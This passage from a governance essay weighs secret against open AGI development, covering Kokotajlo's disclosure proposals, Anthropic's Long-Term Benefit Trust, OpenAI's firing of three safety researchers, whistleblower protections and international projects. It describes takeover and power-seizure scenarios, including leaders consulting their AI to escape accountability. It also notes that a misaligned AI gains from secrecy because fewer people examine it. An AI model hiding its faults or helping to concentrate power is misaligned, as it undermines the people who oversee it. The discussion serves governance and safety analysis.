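Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House even if its leaders have selfish aims, because a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew about it and believed it had to be kept from China would be more likely to call the whistleblower a traitor.

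His fourth step could happen even if the leaders aren't malicious. They may have made reckless decisions along the way and fear a trial if they give up power. They might then ask their AI for advice on avoiding one, which it would be very good at giving.

He supports the third step by comparing AI with rockets. SpaceX has detailed simulations and well-understood physics to work with, yet its new Starship rocket kept blowing up, and its engineers had to fix each fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what aims a system will acquire in training. A reader added that a misaligned AI would itself benefit from secrecy, since fewer people would be looking for its faults and it would have fewer people to win over.

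The first step is open to more doubt. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* thought competition would probably keep any isolated group from pulling far ahead. Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought outsiders could guess what a leading company was working on, because everyone knows which problems remain. But a good guess about a project's progress doesn't reveal whether its AI is safe. Large companies have also become somewhat less secretive since 2025 by admitting outside assessors. A twenty-person charity without assessors would fit Kokotajlo's description better than those companies do, because even fewer people would make its decisions.

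### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would cause a fierce race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He wanted good people to build AGI first. By 2025 he thought that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcing a breakthrough would make little difference. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about any American project whether or not the public did, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

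He had also become less confident in good people, because he expected the arrival of AGI to be so chaotic that even they would be tempted to abuse their power. And he had come to believe there was a real alternative in which nobody gained that much power.

His alternative keeps the weights away from terrorists but opens up much of the rest:

- **Promises.** Chief executives publicly declare that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
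- **Capabilities.** Once a company's AI reaches an agreed score on certain tests, the company publishes the best results of its internal models.
- **Research access.** At least 10,000 outside researchers can use every model that the company still uses internally, under close monitoring.
- **Safety case.** The company publishes its argument that it isn't endangering the public and keeps it up to date. Employees may criticise it publicly without asking permission.

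Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety case and studying the models. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, and that he is less sure of these policies than of the problem.

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo would both keep the code secret, so they mainly disagree about what else to disclose. Kokotajlo thinks a safety argument gives rivals little help in racing. Yudkowsky's fear of leaked ideas is a serious objection if the safety argument depends on a new design, as Lantern's might. It is a much weaker objection to publishing test results. With 20 employees, Lantern couldn't supervise 10,000 outsiders, but even 100 would be five times its staff.

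A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* worried that these measures would help rival American companies by pointing them towards the right research and attracting investors. Another replied that the rules should apply to every company, and that people in the industry mostly know what their rivals are doing already. The first commenter also came to agree that monitoring for misuse could work well with a limited number of researchers. These replies assume that a government imposes the rules on everyone. If Lantern alone disclosed its results, its rivals would gain information without sharing their own.

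### Would publicity just hand control to a government?

Another reader thought Kokotajlo's proposals could not prevent a concentration of power. The reader argued that whoever chooses a superintelligence's aims decides the future, so the important question is who chooses. The developers do if they keep quiet, and the president does if they tell him. If they tell the public and try to organise a democratic decision, the government will notice and take over. Even if it didn't, nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity, so the result might be arbitrary or harmful.

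The reader saw only three possibilities:

- A small group holds the power, and everyone hopes that it behaves well.
- An unreliable process, such as a flawed vote, decides.
- People stop developing superintelligence and look for slower ways to increase human intelligence.

Someone suggested pausing AI development until researchers found a fair way to combine people's preferences and governments made it law. The first reader doubted anyone would do this, since governments already ignore many good ideas.

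The objection is strong against a project that says nothing until its superintelligence is nearly ready, because the public would have no time to organise. Kokotajlo wants disclosure to start much earlier. He also expects the president to know about a secret project. Secrecy would still exclude Congress, the courts, the press and other countries, which are most able to restrain a president. Outsiders can also restrain an AI developer, as in 2025, when two state attorneys general made OpenAI keep its foundation in charge after critics had examined its plans in public.

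The objection also assumes that a single choice about one system settles everything. That is plausible in a fast takeoff. If progress is slower, many governments and companies will make many such choices, and publicity will give them a chance to correct the bad ones.

### Does it help if the group is a non-profit?

A charity has the advantage of having no owners who would get rich by releasing an AI too early. At Anthropic, each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If they delay a risky model and the share price falls, they may each lose billions, while Lantern's researchers would lose nothing comparable.

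Money is only one reason to take risks with AGI. People who want power, or fame for saving the world, can pursue those ambitions at a non-profit, and even a sincere group can be wrong.

Non-profit status can make errors last longer if the board chooses its own successors, as OpenAI's original directors did. Suppose Lantern's founders appoint trustees who share their belief that the design is safe, and those trustees later appoint others who agree. No shareholders or voters can replace the trustees, and an attorney general can't step in simply because they have misjudged an AI.

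Strong shared beliefs can also silence criticism. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* cites former Anthropic employees who said it was difficult to contradict the company's prevailing view of existential risk. The employees are unnamed, and Anthropic is a company rather than a charity, but a charity that recruits people for their devotion to a cause could easily have the same problem.

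### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to combine investors' money with overseers who have no financial stake. It went public on 19 November 2026, and its filing that October describes two unusual shares, each of which gives its holder votes but no money:

- **The founders' share.** A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.
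- **The trust's share.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds it and uses it to elect directors. It has no expiry date.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still keep this control. At the time of the filing, four of the five trustee seats were filled, and the trustees included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

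News reports usually say that the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a weaker power. The trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

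Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can replace their own three directors with people who will vote against the release. They still need a fourth vote, and if the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can't remove that director without the committee's consent. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It is also unclear whether the board would decide on the release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on such questions.

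The founders could also get rid of the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of shareholder votes supported it, NPR reports. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Employees own an estimated $232 billion of the company, so they have a strong financial interest in such a dispute.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which protects them from one temptation. But they choose their own successors, as a charity's board often does. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and Anthropic says the trustees now consult it when they select new ones. Frazier called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing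 the trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't read all the rules.

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others. The trust was meant to deal with extreme events, not everyday business. No public dispute has yet tested whether it could stop the founders from doing something they badly wanted.

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's powers over OpenAI's business are stronger than the trust's, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the foundation's safety committee intervenes.

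Only a few people have the expertise and reputation to oversee an AI developer. Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky singled out in 2017, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business. A secretive charity would compete for the same people and might end up choosing its founders' friends instead.

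Lantern could improve on both arrangements without giving up much. Three outside bodies, such as a university, a scientific academy and a court, could each appoint one guardian, and Lantern could require two guardians' consent before any large training run or release. The guardians could then stop a particular action without a fight over who sits on the board. Lantern could publish these rules in full, because they reveal nothing about the design of its AI.

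Public companies have one advantage over a small charity, which is that they must publish detailed finances and warn investors about risks. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that he expects investors' questions to bring out much more information about Anthropic. Lantern's few donors could ask similar questions but would have no reason to publish the answers.

### Can insiders warn the public?

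When outsiders can't see a project, they depend heavily on its staff to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

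The researchers believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its business interests. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing.

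Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

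OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct of the three safety researchers it fired went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but did not describe it. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented.

Neither side has shown the public enough to settle the matter. A company may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and a closed project needs rules on confidential information. But those rules give it an easy excuse for removing critics. The firings may discourage other staff from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is true, because they can't tell what the three did wrong.

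Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors the following month. OpenAI's safety committee could do more to restore trust by examining the evidence and publishing its conclusion.

Public warnings sometimes seem to work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and supporting embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. METR's evaluators arrived at Anthropic the next month, though the company may already have been planning this.

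A whistleblower at Lantern would be in a weaker position. Among only twenty researchers, anyone who complained anonymously would soon be identified, and few journalists would be interested in an obscure charity. Proving that the design was dangerous might also mean revealing it. Yudkowsky's standard for closure could make warnings even less likely, because a group that employs only people who agree with secrecy will tend to exclude those most willing to break it.

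The law might not do much to protect Lantern employees who report dangers. In 2025 California passed a law that protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers from AI to the authorities, but as passed it covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or have started to. Lantern could stay below that threshold because its training algorithm needs little compute. Lantern could instead name an outsider in advance, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and allow any employee to show that person anything. The judge could then warn the public without publishing the design.

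### One project for everyone

Some people would prefer a single large project under one or more governments. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to build advanced AI. A year later a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to win the race to AGI.

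A government could pay for the computers and guard them far better than a charity could. But a national project would probably make rival countries race harder. It would also create the kind of secret group Kokotajlo fears, with the president inside and most other people shut out. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the West's AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

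Yudkowsky imagined a global project that was far ahead of everyone else and could spend ten extra years on alignment. He called this "unrealistic" and advised against trying it. He thought the attempt would only create another dangerous competitor, and that if its AGI did obey orders, the politicians in command might use it to cause enormous suffering. He preferred a voluntary version, in which most good researchers join one trustworthy project and regard competing with it as harmful, but he thought even that would be extremely difficult to achieve.

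An international project might be easier to trust if its members distrusted one another. The United States and China, for example, would each want inspectors inside to check that the other wasn't secretly giving the AI orders. More people would know the design, but leaks between the two main rivals would no longer matter. The members could still agree to use the AI against everyone else, and a country that left the project would still know the design.
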